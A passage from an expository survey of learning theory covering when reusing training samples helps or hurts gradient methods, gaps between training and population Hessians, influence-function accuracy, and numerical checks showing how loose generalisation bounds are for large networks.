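Under this condition, about 1/ε³ gradients are enough, so a million examples give a squared gradient of n^(−2/3) = 0.0001, ten times smaller than for SGD. Arjevani and colleagues prove that no method can improve on the 1/ε³ order, and that without the condition the requirement remains 1/ε⁴.

The reuse bound d/n is now smaller only when d is below n^(1/3), which is 100 for a million examples. This comparison is fairer because Lei's theorem already assumes that every per-example loss is L-smooth, which implies mean-squared smoothness.

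### When a second pass hurts

All of these comparisons are between upper bounds, so they don't show that reuse does any harm. Vansover-Hager and colleagues do show it, for convex losses with bounded slopes and kinks, and parameters confined to a ball of radius 1. One pass with η = 1/√n achieves the best possible excess risk, of order 1/√n. Their Theorem 3.1 covers two or more passes, in any order. For every n there is a problem with about 512n parameters on which, with probability ½, the excess risk is at least of order

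min(η√T + 1/(ηT), 1).

With η = 1/√n and T = 2n, the term η√T is √2, so the bound does not shrink as n grows, and a second pass can undo the progress made in the first.

The construction starts with a list of more than 2ⁿ vectors of zeros and ones, no two of which overlap much. Each example is a random subset of the list that includes each vector with probability ½. The loss on an example is flat until w lines up with one of the vectors in its subset, and then rises. A given vector is missing from all n training subsets with probability 2^(−n), and the list is long enough that at least one vector u is probably missing from all of them. Moving w towards u leaves the training loss flat but raises the loss on half of all new examples.

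A second term in the loss has a kink at the origin, where many subgradients are valid. One of them is zero, and others push w along a single coordinate. A rule that chooses among them using every example seen so far can keep w at zero for the first pass, compute u, and then push w along one coordinate of u at each step. After about n steps of length 1/√n in different coordinates, w has moved a distance of order 1.

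An ordinary loss function knows nothing about the training set, so this rule looks like cheating. The remedy comes from Livni (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, and uses one extra parameter x as a memory:

1. Assign a number a(z) to every possible example z, and add the tiny term γ(½x² − a(z)x) to its loss.
2. A gradient step on z then changes x to (1 − γη)x + γη·a(z). For suitable numbers, each possible history of examples leads to a different value of x.
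3. The gradient with respect to w can therefore depend on the history, because it can depend on x.
4. The number of possible histories is finite, so training can visit only finitely many points. Livni builds one convex function with bounded slopes that has the required gradient at each of them. It is differentiable there, so the choice of subgradient no longer matters.

Livni applied this to full-batch gradient descent, which uses the entire training set in its first step. With step size 1/√T, the excess risk can be of order d/n + 1/√n, no better than that of the worst minimiser of the training risk. SGD can store only the examples it has already used, so every new example in the first pass is independent of the parameters, and overfitting of this kind cannot begin until the second pass. If SGD draws with replacement, the lower bound applies after about n·log n steps, or 14 million steps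 for a million examples.

For 34 passes or more, the explicit constant in the proof is about 1/24,000, so the proven harm exceeds 1/√n only beyond roughly 600 million examples. The harm also depends on the loss having kinks. For smooth convex losses, stability limits the extra error from reuse to order ηT/n, which is K/√n after K passes with η = 1/√n, so a second pass can do little damage. Vansover-Hager and colleagues leave open the exact behaviour in the smooth case.

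With smooth losses, reusing samples can also hurt through the step size. *The Fourth Quadrant* (Ranade and Sahai, 2026) studies least squares where each input has one informative coordinate of size √γ and d nuisance coordinates. The nuisance parts of different training inputs are orthogonal and have squared length d. The label is the informative coordinate divided by √γ, so every training label is 1.

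With a single training example, γ = 1,000 and d = 50,000, the test error after one step from zero is (γη − 1)² + dη². Always predicting zero gives an error of 1.

| Step size | Test error | Squared error on the training example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00002, fits the example exactly | 0.96 | 0 |
| 0.00095, best for new data | 0.048 | 2,263 |

The large step gives the informative coordinate nearly the right weight, but the resulting model predicts 48.6 for an example whose label is 1. A second step of the same size on the same example would multiply the residual by −47.6, and training would diverge. The model after the first step predicts new data well, even though its training gradient has norm about 10,700 and its population gradient about 1.5, so the gap between them is thousands of times larger than the population gradient.

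The same conflict persists with more examples, for n between about d/γ² and d/γ. In this range, every good predictor built from the training inputs has a larger training error than the zero predictor. Full-batch descent with a stable step size lowers the training error from the start, so it cannot reach a good predictor. One-pass SGD can, and it matches the best such predictor up to a logarithmic factor. For γ = 100 and d = 50,000, fitting 500 examples exactly gives a test error of 0.25. The best predictor reaches the same error with about 15 examples. Exactly orthogonal inputs are an idealisation, but Ranade and Sahai report the same thresholds for normally distributed data.

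### When reuse helps

In other problems, one pass is too short. *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse* (2025) considers inputs whose variance in the j-th direction falls like j^(−a), with that direction's share of the risk falling like j^(−b). SGD needs about j^a steps to learn direction j, so one pass over n samples learns about n^(1/a) directions and leaves an excess risk of order n^(−(b−1)/a). If a is larger than b and the model is large enough, n^(a/b − 1) passes lower the excess risk to order n^(−(b−1)/b), up to logarithmic factors.

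For a = 3, b = 2 and a million examples, one pass learns about 100 directions and leaves an error of 0.01, while a thousand passes learn about 1,000 directions and leave an error of 0.001. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) defines the effective reuse rate as how many times larger the dataset would have to be for one pass to match K passes, each with its best step size. Here one pass would need a billion examples, so the rate is 1,000 and each repeated pass helps as much as a pass over new data.

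Nonconvex evidence comes from Kovačević, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD*. They study a single-index model, in which the label depends on the input only through one hidden direction θ*:

y = s(⟨x, θ*⟩), with x ~ N(0, I) in d dimensions and ‖θ*‖ = 1.

The labels have no noise, and s is either the square s(u) = u² or a version that levels off once u² exceeds a constant M. The student model uses the same s, and training has to find θ*. In principle, a number of examples proportional to d is enough. Ben Arous and colleagues (2021) had already shown that one-pass SGD needs at least order d·log d examples for step sizes up to order 1/d.

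The extra logarithm comes from the start of training. A random initial direction θ has an overlap ⟨θ, θ*⟩ of only about 1/√d. With steps of order 1/d, which control the noise, the overlap grows by a constant factor about every d steps. Reaching a constant overlap takes about log d such rounds, each using d new examples. Full-batch descent also needs about log d rounds, but it can use the same examples in all of them.

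To see what those rounds do, take the correlation loss −y·s(⟨x, θ⟩) with s(u) = u², and keep θ at length 1. The training gradient is −Aθ, where

A = (2/n)·Σᵢ yᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ.

Following it amounts to repeatedly multiplying θ by A, which turns θ towards the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. The expected value of A has eigenvalue 6 along θ* and 2 in every other direction, so θ should turn towards θ*. But the largest label among n examples is of order log n, and that example alone gives A an eigenvalue of order d·log n/n. If n is much smaller than d·log d, this eigenvalue exceeds 6 and θ ends up nearly perpendicular to θ*, so reusing samples doesn't help for the plain square.

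Making s level off removes the extreme labels. Theorem 3.2 then shows that n ≥ C·M⁴·d examples suffice for an overlap of at least 1 − C(e^(−M/2) + (d/n)^(1/5)). Theorem 4.1 covers ordinary gradient descent on the squared loss, started from a tiny vector. With n again proportional to d, gradient descent recovers θ* exactly in the limit, and the error shrinks geometrically after about log d/η steps.

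The gain is a factor of log d, which is about 14 for a million dimensions. For M = 8 the factor M⁴ is 4,096, and the sharper analysis that Kovačević and colleagues sketch still has a factor of about 65. The theorem therefore establishes how the required number of examples grows with d, but it doesn't show that full-batch descent needs fewer examples at a realistic size. Their simulations with M = 8 are more encouraging, since the overlap at a fixed n/d hardly changes with d.

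A bound on the size of the gap does not capture this advantage. With d = 10,000 and n = 100,000, the population gradient at a random start has norm about 0.04 and the gap has norm about 1, so the descent inequality doesn't guarantee progress even on the first step. But the gap comes from the same random matrix at every step, and repeated multiplication by that matrix magnifies the component along its top eigenvector, however small it is at first. The direction of that eigenvector matters, and the usual proof discards it because it keeps only the norm of the gap, adding it as a penalty at each step.

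Even two passes can help with some other functions s. After SGD takes a step on an example, the model's output on it has shifted by an amount that depends on its label, so the second gradient contains a nonlinear function of the label, which can make the hidden direction easier to find. Kovačević and colleagues point out that one-pass SGD with a modified loss obtains the same gain, and that the effect cannot remove the logarithm for even functions such as the square.

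*The Minimax Complexity of Federated Optimization Under Interpolation* (Novoselov, Dorn and colleagues, 2026) gives the limit on how much reusing samples can help when the losses are smooth and convex and share a minimiser. Suppose that 100 machines each compute 1,000 gradients between exchanges, for 10 rounds, and set all constants to 1. If each gradient has fresh noise and no further structure, the best possible excess risk is of order 0.0001. If the machines can return to a stored example at new parameters, it is of order 0.00001 + 1/S, where S is the number of distinct examples, up to a million. Reuse therefore lowers the risk by a factor of about nine with a million distinct examples, but has no advantage with 10,000.

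### Following reused data exactly

Some analyses avoid bounding the gap by calculating what training does at every step. The running example shows the idea. After t steps of full-batch descent, let a = (1 − η)^t be the share of the starting error that remains. From distance 10, and averaging over training sets, the excess risk is

½·(100a² + 0.01(1 − a)²).

This is smallest at a ≈ 0.0001, or about 87 steps for η = 0.1, where it is 0.0049995. Training indefinitely gives 0.005. The exact formula shows that early stopping helps here by only about 0.01%, which no upper bound could establish.

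Han and Imaizumi (2025), in *Precise Gradient Descent Training Dynamics for Finite-Width Multi-Layer Neural Networks*, do the same for networks with several trained layers. The labels follow a noisy single-index model, and the inputs have independent coordinates. The width and depth of the network stay bounded. The number of examples n and the input dimension d grow in proportion, so a uniform bound of order √(d/n) would not shrink.

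Their theory, called state evolution, describes each step by a small set of Gaussian variables. On a new input, the first layer's outputs behave like a fresh Gaussian draw. On a training input, they are a nonlinear function of that draw and earlier draws, because previous updates already used the example. Computing the average error in both cases gives the training and test errors at each step, whose difference is the exact loss gap.

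Han and Imaizumi also use the calculation to obtain a consistent estimate of the test error at every step of gradient descent. This adds a few closed-form computations and requires neither a holdout set nor knowledge of the true function. A user could use the estimate to decide when to stop training. However, it relies on their assumptions about the data, which images and text do not satisfy.

When each step uses a fresh example, the current parameters are independent of that example. *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (Ren, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this one-pass SGD on a target made of many hidden directions with different weights. Each direction stays almost unlearned for a long time and is then learned abruptly, with the most heavily weighted directions learned first. If the weight of the p-th direction is proportional to 1/p, its waiting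 time is proportional to p, and the sudden drops in error add up to a smooth curve, with squared error falling like 1/t in training time t.

### Language models and small datasets

One pass is the natural reference point for pretraining large language models because text has long been plentiful relative to computing budgets, but that is changing. Kovačević and colleagues describe pretraining as entering a "data-constrained" regime, in which researchers compare the scaling of single-epoch and multi-epoch runs (an epoch is one pass). The linear-regression result on data reuse agrees with language-model experiments by Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in which repeated text could substitute for new text up to a point.

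The bounds for reused and fresh samples differ greatly at the scale of large language models. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has d = 175 billion parameters, and Han and Imaizumi list its training data at about 300 billion tokens (word fragments). If 2,000 tokens count as one example, the number of examples n is 150 million. With all constants set to 1, the reuse bound d/n is then about 1,200, and the one-pass rate 1/√n is about 0.00008. The one-pass rate requires independent examples, and a web page that appears several times in the data breaks that assumption within the first pass.

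Training on small datasets can take many epochs. Banerjee and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, and Lei and Tang trained for 200, so a one-pass guarantee covers at most the first 1% of such training.

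## The gap between training and population Hessians

A small gradient does not distinguish a minimum from a saddle point or a maximum. The Hessian does, but we can compute only the Hessian of F_S from the training data, and several tasks depend on how far it is from the Hessian of F. To show that a training minimum is not a saddle of the population risk, we have to know that F also curves upwards there, and to show that a population minimum lies nearby, we have to know how strongly it curves. Newton's method multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Hessian, so an error in the Hessian changes the direction and length of the step. Influence estimates, which predict how a trained model would change if we removed some training examples, use the same inverse.

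### How the gap changes eigenvalues

If the Hessian gap at w is at most g, no curvature differs by more than g between F_S and F. The smallest eigenvalue is the smallest curvature along any direction, so

λ_min(∇²F(w)) ≥ λ_min(∇²F_S(w)) − g.

By Weyl's inequality, the kth largest eigenvalues of the two matrices differ by at most g for every k.

At a training minimum, the smallest eigenvalue of ∇²F_S is at least zero, which guarantees only that the curvature of F is at least −g in every direction. If the smallest training eigenvalue is 0.5 and g is 0.2, the curvature of F is at least 0.3 in every direction.

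The same subtraction locates a population minimum. Suppose F_S has curvature at least μ throughout a ball around its minimum ŵ, and the Hessian gap in the ball is at most μ/2. Then F has curvature at least μ/2 in the ball. Since the gradient of F_S is zero at ŵ, the gradient of F there equals the gradient gap e. Along any ray from ŵ, the slope of F at distance s is at least μs/2 − ‖e‖, which is positive once s exceeds 2‖e‖/μ. If the ball's radius is larger than 2‖e‖/μ, F has exactly one minimum in the ball, within 2‖e‖/μ of ŵ, and the excess risk of ŵ relative to that minimum is at most ‖e‖²/μ. With μ = 0.5 and a gradient gap of 0.05, the distance is at most 0.2 and the excess risk at most 0.005.

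A small gradient gap does not guarantee that a stationary point has the same type for the training loss as for the population risk. Let the population risk be F(w) = ½w² and the training loss be F_S(w) = ½w² + 0.0002·cos(100w). Their slopes differ by at most 0.02, but their curvatures differ by up to 2. F has its minimum at zero, where F_S has curvature −1 and therefore a maximum. F_S has minima on either side, at about ±0.019. Gradient descent on F_S ends at one of these minima, where the population risk is only about 0.00018 above its minimum. Newton's method started close to zero converges to the maximum.

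### Linear regression

In linear regression, the loss on an example (x, y) is ½(y − ⟨w, x⟩)², and its Hessian is xxᵀ. The training Hessian is therefore the average of xᵢxᵢᵀ over the training set, and the population Hessian is E[xxᵀ]. If the inputs have mean zero, these are the sample covariance and the true covariance. Neither depends on w, so the gap between them is the same at every w, including the trained model.

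Suppose the inputs are normal with covariance I, so F has curvature 1 in every direction. When d and n are large, the nonzero eigenvalues of the sample covariance lie between (1 − √(d/n))² and (1 + √(d/n))², by the Marchenko–Pastur law from random matrix theory.

| d/n | Eigenvalues of the training Hessian | Hessian gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.81 to 1.21 | 0.21 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 to 2.25 | 1.25 |
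| 1 | near 0 to 4 | 3 |
| 4 | three quarters are 0, the rest 1 to 9 | 8 |

The matrix xxᵀ has curvature only along x, so the training risk F_S over n examples has curvature in at most n orthogonal directions. With four parameters per example, F_S is flat in at least three quarters of the dimensions, while the population risk F has the same curvature in every direction.

The gap in the table equals 2√(d/n) + d/n. It is large because it is measured along the worst direction. Along a direction chosen in advance, the training curvature is an average of n squared normal variables, with a standard deviation of √(2/n), or 0.014 for 10,000 examples. With the same number of examples and d = 100, the curvature along the worst direction is off by 0.21, about fifteen times that standard deviation.

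Small eigenvalues of the training Hessian also amplify the gradient gap. If the labels have noise of variance 1, the training minimum differs from w* by the inverse of the training Hessian times the training gradient at w*. Its average excess risk is d/(2(n − d − 1)), while using the population Hessian instead would give d/(2n). With 10,000 examples, the two values are 0.00505 and 0.005 for 100 parameters, 0.5 and 0.25 for 5,000, and 50 and 0.5 for 9,900.

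When the input variance differs across directions, subtracting the gap from the population curvature can give a loose lower bound on the training curvature. Suppose d/n = 0.01 and the inputs have variance 1 in most directions and 0.01 in a few. The gap is still about 0.2, and 0.01 − 0.2 is negative, so Weyl's inequality gives no useful lower bound for the flat directions. But rescaling the inputs to covariance I shows that the training curvature is between 0.81 and 1.21 times the population curvature in every direction. This relative comparison requires n to be larger than d. The gap, however, need not grow with d. For normal inputs whose variance in the j-th direction is 1/j², it is of order √(1.64/n) in any dimension, or 0.013 for 10,000 examples.

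### A uniform bound on the Hessian gap

For losses whose Hessian depends on w, Theorem 1(b) of Mei and colleagues (2017) bounds the gap throughout a ball. Like their gradient bound, it assumes a limit on how fast per-example Hessians change, expressed through J(z) and its mean J*. It also assumes that, along any single direction, the curvature of the loss on a random example deviates from its mean with tails no heavier than those of an exponential variable of scale τ².

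If n is at least C·d·log d, then with probability at least 1 − δ the Hessian gap at every w in the ball is at most

τ²·√(C·d·log n/n).

The constant C is the same as in the gradient bound. The exponential tails allow for cases such as regression, where the curvature along v is the square of a normal variable.

The proof uses the covering argument with three changes:

1. The list of directions is finer. For a symmetric matrix, 12^d unit vectors are enough that the operator norm is at most twice the largest curvature along a listed vector.
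2. At a single centre and direction, Bernstein's inequality for exponential tails bounds the chance of a deviation t by 2·exp(−cn·min(t²/τ⁴, t/τ²)). After the union bound, the deviation is of order τ²(√(d·log n/n) + d·log n/n).
3. Between centres, the Hessian changes by at most J(z) times the spacing, which the proof takes to be of order 1/(J*nd).

The two terms in the second step correspond to the 2√(d/n) and d/n terms in the regression example. The condition on n keeps the d·log n/n term below the square-root term, so the theorem can leave it out. With more parameters than examples, the d·log n/n term would be larger, just as d/n exceeds 2√(d/n) in the regression example when d/n is above 4.

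Mei and colleagues also treat the case where d exceeds n, for parameters with at most s nonzero entries. Theorem 3(b) bounds the difference between training and population curvature by τ²√(C·s·log(nd)/n), over all such w and all directions with at most s nonzero entries. With s = 20, n = 10,000, d = 40,000 and the constants set to 1, the bound is 0.2, whereas the full Hessian gap in the regression example with the same d/n is 8.

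### Matching the stationary points

Once both the gradient and Hessian gaps are bounded, we can compare the whole landscape of F_S with that of F. Theorem 2 of Mei and colleagues requires the population risk F to be strongly Morse. F is (ε, η)-strongly Morse in a ball if the gradient norm exceeds ε on the boundary and if, at every interior point where it is at most ε, all eigenvalues of the Hessian are at least η in absolute value. This condition allows saddles, as long as F curves clearly upwards or downwards along every eigenvector of the Hessian.

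The theorem needs a sample size of at least

n ≥ 4C·d·log n·max(τ²/ε², τ⁴/η²),

which makes the gradient gap at most ε/2 and the Hessian gap at most η/2 throughout the ball. With probability at least 1 − δ, the stationary points of F_S then match those of F one to one, and matched points have the same number of negative eigenvalues. Minima correspond to minima and saddles to saddles. If the Hessian of F changes by at most κ times the distance moved, and n is also at least 4C·d·log n·κ²τ²/η⁴, then matched points are at most

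(2τ/η)·√(C·d·log n/n)

apart. This is twice the bound on the gradient gap divided by the curvature.

The proof begins with the set of points where the gradient of F has norm below ε. Outside this set, the training gradient has norm at least ε/2, so F_S has no stationary points there. The set splits into connected components, which the proof handles one at a time.

1. A piece contains at most one stationary point of F. If it contained two, the function ½‖∇F‖² would be zero at both and positive between them. Any path from one to the other would have to cross a ridge, and at the lowest pass over the ridge the derivative ∇²F·∇F would be zero although ∇F is not. The Hessian would then have a zero eigenvalue, which the strongly Morse condition forbids.
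2. The number of negative eigenvalues of ∇²F is constant on a piece, because no eigenvalue can cross the band between −η and η. A Hessian gap of at most η/2 cannot push an eigenvalue across zero, so ∇²F_S has the same number of negative eigenvalues.
3. On the boundary of the piece, ∇F has norm ε and differs from ∇F_S by at most ε/2. We can therefore blend one into the other without passing through zero. A theorem from topology then implies that F and F_S have the same total when we count each stationary point as +1 or −1 according to the sign of its Hessian's determinant. By step 2, all the stationary points of F_S in the piece have the same sign and cannot cancel, so F_S has exactly as many as F, either one or none.

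In one dimension, the piece around a minimum of F is an interval, and the slope of F is −ε at its left end and ε at its right end. The slope of F_S is therefore negative at the left end and positive at the right end. Because F_S curves upwards, its slope increases throughout the interval, so the slope is zero exactly once. In the cosine example, the Hessian gap of 2 is large enough that F_S does not curve upwards throughout the interval, and F_S has three stationary points instead of one.

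With d = 100, ε = η = 0.1 and the other constants set to 1, matching the points requires about 530,000 examples. The distance bound requires about 72 million, and at that size the matched points are within 0.1 of each other.

To use the theorem, we have to analyse the population risk by hand, which Mei and colleagues do for three problems. For sigmoid classification with squared loss, if the inputs have light tails and vary in every direction, and n is at least of order d·log d, then F_S has a single local minimum in the ball. Gradient descent from any start not too far from the true weights converges to it geometrically, at a rate that does not depend on d or n. They prove a similar result for robust regression. For a mixture of two equally likely normal clusters, they show that F_S has exactly two global minima, which differ only in the order of the clusters. This last proof uses only that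 the smallest eigenvalue of the population Hessian is bounded away from zero near stationary points, which is weaker than the strongly Morse condition but enough to match the minima.

### Curvature around one solution

Some problems have too many stationary points for a complete match, but a guarantee around the true parameters may be enough. In *Sample Complexity of Branch-length Estimation by Maximum Likelihood* (2025), Clancy, Lyu and Roch study evolutionary trees in which a two-valued trait passes from the root to the leaves and flips along each edge with an unknown probability. We observe the trait only at the leaves, in n independent repetitions, and estimate all the flip probabilities. The likelihood can have exponentially many stationary points, and a published example with four leaves and two observations has several global maxima.

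The proof uses three facts: the population risk curves upwards in a box around the true parameters, the entries of its Hessian change gradually, and no per-sample Hessian is too large. A uniform version of the matrix Bernstein inequality then implies that F_S also curves upwards throughout the box. This helps an optimiser only if it starts inside the box. If the flip probabilities are of order q, the size of the box is of order q and does not shrink as the tree grows. The training minimum in the box lies within order √(d/n) of the true parameters, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of edges.

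The theorem requires n to be at least (C/q)^(D+8)·log(1/δ), where D is the longest path between two leaves. In a balanced tree, D grows like the logarithm of the number of leaves, so the required n is polynomial in the size of the tree, but the exponent is large. Even for the smallest tree considered, which has four leaves and D = 3, the theorem requires more than 10¹¹ observations when q = 0.1 and C = 1.

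### Newton steps and influence estimates

Two approximations estimate how a trained model ŵ would change if we removed a set T of k training examples, without retraining it, which is slow. Let H be the sum of the per-example Hessians at ŵ over the whole training set, and let H_T be the sum over the examples outside T.

- Influence function: ŵ + H⁻¹·Σ_{i∈T} ∇f(ŵ; zᵢ)
- Newton step: ŵ + H_T⁻¹·Σ_{i∈T} ∇f(ŵ; zᵢ)

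The influence function and the Newton step differ only in the Hessian they use. The influence function can reuse one inverse Hessian for every set T, while the Newton step needs a new one for each T.

For a quadratic loss, the Newton step gives the exact change, so the influence function's error can be calculated directly. In the running example, H = n·I and H_T = (n − k)·I, so the influence function gives 1 − k/n times the true change. In linear regression, the true change from removing one example is its influence estimate divided by 1 − h, where h = xᵀH⁻¹x averages d/n over the training set. For an example with average h, the estimate is about 1% too small with 100 examples per parameter and about half the true change with two.

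Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, prove the same pattern for logistic regression with normal inputs, when k and d are much smaller than √n. For a random set T, up to logarithms, the average error of the Newton step is of order kd/n², and the influence function differs from the Newton step by order √(kd)·(k + d)/n². Removing k random examples moves the model by about √(kd)/n, so the relative errors are √(kd)/n for the Newton step and (k + d)/n for the influence function. With a million examples, 100 parameters and one removed example, these are about 0.00001 and 0.0001. The Newton step's advantage is greatest when k and d are very different, and the two errors are of the same order when k = d. Lower bounds match these rates up to logarithms.

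Older analyses assumed that the remaining loss has a positive minimum curvature across all parameter settings. Logistic regression has no such minimum, because its curvature decays exponentially as the weights grow. Adding a penalty of strength λ supplies one, but the error bounds then scale as 1/λ³. For the usual choice, λ of order d/n, Rubinstein and Hopkins calculate a bound of about k²n/d², which grows as the amount of data increases.

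Their own theorem requires curvature only in a small region around the Newton step. The proof bounds the gradient that remains after the step and divides this bound by the curvature in the region. The result is a distance from the new point within which the remaining loss has a local minimum. The same argument located a population minimum near ŵ, but here the losses on the full and reduced training sets replace F_S and F.

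To show that logistic regression has the required curvature, they prove that the Hessian gap is of order √(d/n), up to logarithms, at all weights of bounded norm. The proof combines random signs with a cover over pairs of a weight vector and a direction. Because the population curvature is at least e^(−c‖w‖) for some constant c, the training curvature is at least

e^(−c‖w‖) − O(√(d/n)), up to logarithms.

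With c and the other constants equal to 1 and 10,000 examples per parameter, this is positive as long as ‖w‖ is below 4.6. They also show that the curvature remains after removing any set of up to order n/log n examples, so no choice of T can flatten the loss.

A method that needs less computation comes close to the accuracy of the Newton step. It adds up the Newton steps for removing each example separately and multiplies the sum by n/(n − k). For random sets it has the same error rate, kd/n², and, conveniently, each example still has a fixed contribution. Rubinstein and Hopkins compared the methods with full retraining on synthetic data with n = 65,536 and d = 512, and on film reviews that a fixed language model had converted to numerical features. In both cases, this method and the Newton step were much more accurate than influence functions, especially for large removals. The synthetic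 test is outside the range of the theorem because d is above √n = 256.

### Choosing comparison pairs for language models

The parameter count in a bound on the Hessian gap can be smaller if the data leave some directions undetermined. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) uses this for language models that learn from human preferences. Annotators mark the better of two answers to the same prompt, and direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on these labels with a logistic loss. Labels cost much more than answers, so the problem is to choose which n pairs to send to annotators.

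The loss on a pair depends only on the difference between the scores of its two answers. A change of parameters that raises the scores of all answers to a prompt equally has no effect, and the Hessian is flat along it. Han and colleagues therefore restrict the parameters to the space spanned by the gradients of the score differences, whose dimension d_H they call identifiable. In a small ball around the true parameters, with high probability and up to constants, the Hessian gap is at most

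√(q/n) + q/n, with q = d_H·log n + log(1/δ).

The proof uses the covering argument in d_H dimensions. Let μ be the smallest curvature that the chosen pairs provide in any identifiable direction, excluding the slope of the logistic curve. The training risk has half of the population curvature once the gap between the two Hessians is below a constant times μ, which takes on the order of d_H·log(1/μ)/μ² examples.

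For scores that are linear in the parameters, a relative comparison like the one for regression with uneven inputs needs far fewer examples. If no gradient of a score difference is longer than 1, then μ is at most 1/d_H. When d_H = 1,000 and μ equals this limit of 1/1,000, the relative bound needs about 92,000 examples at δ = 0.01, whereas the bound through the Hessian gap needs about seven billion, multiplied by an unspecified constant.

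For nonlinear scores, the identifiable dimension d_H does not fully replace d. The proof first has to show that the trained parameters lie in the small ball, and the sample size for this step still grows with the full number of parameters. In practice, d_H can also be large. Han and colleagues generated eight answers to each of 175 prompts with the language model GPT-2-large and selected one pair per prompt. Eight answers give seven independent score differences per prompt, so d_H can be as large as 1,225, or seven times the number of labels. The bound on the gap is then above 2.6 even without its logarithms. Selecting pairs with their rule produced a better model than using arbitrary pairs, but the theorem doesn't explain this result.

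### Deep networks

A deep network violates the strongly Morse condition no matter how much data we have. If we multiply the weights of one layer by a positive constant and divide those of the next layer by the same constant, a linear or ReLU network computes the same function. Its minima therefore form continuous curves along which the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue, so no η above zero satisfies the definition. Restricting the parameters to a fixed set of identifiable directions does not help, because the flat directions change with the weights.

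Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Data*, count the flat directions of the population risk for deep linear networks, which have no activation functions. They assume inputs with equal variance in every direction, a target with r equal singular values, and an initialisation that balances the layers. As gradient descent converges, the eigenvalues of the Hessian separate into a large group, a small group and zeros. The large ones exceed the small ones by a factor proportional to the number of layers. With four layers of 10 × 10 weights and r = 5, the network has 400 parameters, and its Hessian has 25 large eigenvalues, 50 small ones and 325 that tend to zero. The architecture causes this uneven spectrum, since the data are even.

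Deng and colleagues review measurements showing that the training Hessian in nonlinear networks has the same general form, with a few large eigenvalues and many near zero. We can't infer the Hessian gap from such a spectrum alone, because the zeros can come from sampling, as in the regression example, or be present in the population Hessian too, as in the deep linear network.

Varying the training set size, n, is one way to look for sampling effects. Cohen and colleagues (2021) found that sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the training Hessian, increases with n. In *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data*, Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto (2026) derive a sharpness that does not depend on n for linear networks with balanced layers that fit the data by least squares. They checked their formulas on small two- and four-layer networks trained on MNIST, FashionMNIST and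 CIFAR-10. With evenly scaled inputs, the predictions for the ten largest eigenvalues became more accurate as training progressed. Singh and colleagues attribute the disagreement with Cohen and colleagues to the loss landscape and the optimiser's behaviour.

Their result assumes that the sample covariance of the inputs is an exact multiple of the identity, which removes the sampling error that causes the gap in regression. With unprocessed inputs, the predicted link between sharpness and the balance of the class labels disappeared. In the regression example, the largest eigenvalue falls from 9 to 1.21 as n grows from d/4 to 100d, at any fixed w. In a trained network, the weights also change with n, so we can't isolate the gap by observing that the largest eigenvalue rises or stays constant.

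Comparing eigenvalues on training and held-out data can also be misleading. In regression with d = n, the Hessians on the training set and on a held-out set of the same size both have eigenvalues between 0 and 4. Their spectra look identical, although each Hessian differs from the population Hessian by 3.

Comparing the curvature along a fixed direction is more informative. Let v be the eigenvector of the largest training eigenvalue. Since v does not depend on the held-out examples, the curvature of the held-out loss along v is an unbiased estimate of the population curvature along v. In the regression example, the curvature along v is 4 on the training data and about 1 on 10,000 held-out examples, with a standard error of 0.014, so the Hessian gap is at least about 3. In a network, the calculation needs only Hessian-vector products, which each take about as long as a few gradients, so it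 avoids storing a d × d matrix.

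## Checking a bound against a real network

A correct bound on the gradient gap can still be too loose to rule anything out for the network we trained. We can check this by putting the network's size into the formula and by measuring the gap on held-out data.

### Putting numbers into the bounds

We assume a network with d = 10 million parameters and n = 1 million training examples, where no per-example gradient is longer than 1. The population gradient is an average of such gradients, so its length is also at most 1. We also assume that the loss is smooth and nonnegative, and that it is zero on every training example. Every per-example training gradient is then zero, so the gap equals the population gradient. The gap is therefore at most 1 before we use any theory, and a bound is vacuous unless it is below 1. The table sets constants and logarithms in the uniform bounds to 1.

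| Bound | Value |
|---|---|
| Longest possible gradient | 1 |
| Uniform convergence, √(d/n) | 3.2 |
| Lei's 2025 bound, √(V_S·d/n) + d/n, with V_S = 0 | 10 |
| Stability of SGD after n steps, 2T/n | 2 |

The exact fit removes the leading term of Lei's bound but leaves d/n. This remaining term is the larger of the two whenever d exceeds n and V_S is at most 1. Reducing √(d/n) to 0.1 would take a billion examples. Other results don't apply at this size. Lei's stopping time for SGD, n²/d², is a hundredth of a step, and the localised bound under the PL condition needs at least a constant times 10 million examples, even if L = μ.

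The covering bound can still be small if no single direction carries much of the noise. It multiplies √(d/n) by τ, the noise in the noisiest direction, which can be much smaller than the gradient's full length. With the explicit constants from the covering argument, a ball of radius 10, and a spacing of 1/n, the bound is about 39τ. If the noise were spread evenly over all 10 million directions, τ would be about 0.0003 and the bound about 0.01. But the bound is below 1 only if the noisiest direction carries less than 0.07% of the gradient variance at every parameter setting in the ball. Banerjee and colleagues found that only a small share of the gradient's coordinates were large, which suggests that real gradients are far from evenly spread.

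Theorems for deep networks can have a similar problem. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) bounds the population risk of a ReLU network with k layers and n training examples at order k⁶/(γ²n), where γ measures how well a linearised version of the network separates the classes. This improves on earlier bounds that grew exponentially with depth. But with k = 10, γ = 0.1 and a million examples, the rate is 100, while the untrained network in this setting outputs zero and has a logistic loss of 0.69. The theorem also requires layer widths of order k¹⁶/γ⁸, which is 10²⁴ units for these values.

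### Shrinking the region to the models that training produces

A ball contains many parameter settings that training never reaches, but replacing it with a smaller region does not always fix the bound. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, constructed problems in which the bound fails even over the smallest possible region.

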